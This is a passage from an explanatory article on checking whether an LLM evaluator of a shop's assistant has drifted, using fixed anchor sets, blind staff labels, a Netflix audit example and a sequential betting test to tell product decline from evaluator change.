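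*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which monitors a single agent run. After each step, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. This could help a team stop a bad run early, but only if the scoring model still behaves as it did when the team set up the test. If that model has changed, an alarm could reflect the change rather than a failing run, as with the shop's alarms.

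### What anchors cannot show

Because anchors never change, they can't reveal accuracy lost on new kinds of output. If the shop expands in Spain and the evaluator misses more failures in Spanish than in English, the evaluator's overall recall will fall while its verdicts on a mostly English anchor set stay the same. Li's method could at best detect that live scores had moved, and it would then attribute the change to the product.

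A new version of the assistant causes the same difficulty, because the anchors are answers that an earlier version wrote. Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it may miss a change that affects only one.

The labels can also become outdated. If the shop starts to require that answers about returns say who pays the postage, the evaluator's verdicts still match the old labels, so the anchor test raises no alarm. When the shop updates the rubric, the evaluator's improved verdicts no longer match the old labels, and the test raises an alarm. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically and setting a new baseline.

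### Fresh labels on current outputs

To cover these gaps, staff need to label a random sample of current answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Their labels give a failure rate that doesn't depend on the evaluator. Comparing the labels with the verdicts also shows how accurate the evaluator is on current answers.

| Anchor verdicts | Failure rate in fresh labels | Likely explanation of a rise in flags |
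|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | The product has got worse |
| Changed | Unchanged | The evaluator has changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The evaluator makes more mistakes on the new outputs |
| Changed | Higher | Both have changed |

When failures are rare, a random sample takes a long time to show whether the product got worse or the evaluator changed. After an alert, the shop can find out sooner by labelling flagged answers, mixed with passed ones so that staff can't guess the evaluator's verdicts.

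In the example where the flag rate rises from 6.5% to 8.5%, about 25 of every 100 flags were real failures before the rise. That number should now be about 44 if the assistant has got worse, or about 19 if the evaluator's specificity has fallen to 93%. If the shop checked 100 randomly chosen flags, it would confuse these two cases less than 1% of the time. The check also works if the extra false flags come from new kinds of answer that the anchors don't cover.

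It can't reveal a fall in recall, for which the shop still needs labels on answers that passed.

Netflix ran a regular audit of this kind during a five-week experiment. Each week, Kong and colleagues sampled about 300 explanations, including some the judge had passed and some it had rejected, and favoured newly added titles. At least three people labelled each explanation. The team compared the judge and each rater with the majority label, and set an alert for when the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. They applied the same rule separately to new titles.

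This threshold adjusts to the difficulty of the week's sample. If three raters match the majority on 94%, 90% and 86% of explanations, the judge has to reach 82%. If they score 97%, 90% and 80%, it needs only 72%. A lower threshold is fair when the explanations are hard to judge, but one careless rater could also lower it and hide a real decline in the judge. The judge never fell below the threshold in those five weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alert would catch real drift.

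The audit was still useful because reading the explanations revealed problems that the agreement figures didn't. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every required criterion and still sounded odd. When a problem kept recurring, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow.

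Staff labels can also drift. The shop can check for this by mixing a few anchors into each batch. If staff now label the anchors differently, either their standard has changed or they have become less consistent. The shop should find out which before it concludes that the evaluator or the assistant has changed.

For a planned release, the shop can label answers one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Zhou and colleagues designed a betting test that works this way to determine whether an update made a model better, worse or about the same. It uses a judge model's predictions to choose which questions people should label. In tests on simulated data and two question-answering datasets, it needed fewer labels than the other methods.

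The method differs most from the usual advice in how it treats questions the judge is confident about. The usual advice is to label mainly the uncertain ones, which suits a fixed number of labels. But a rare, confident mistake could overturn the result, so a betting test that seldom checks for such mistakes has to keep its bets small. In the simulations, the usual approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The shop should therefore have staff label some of the answers its evaluator seems surest about, even if they nearly always agree with it.
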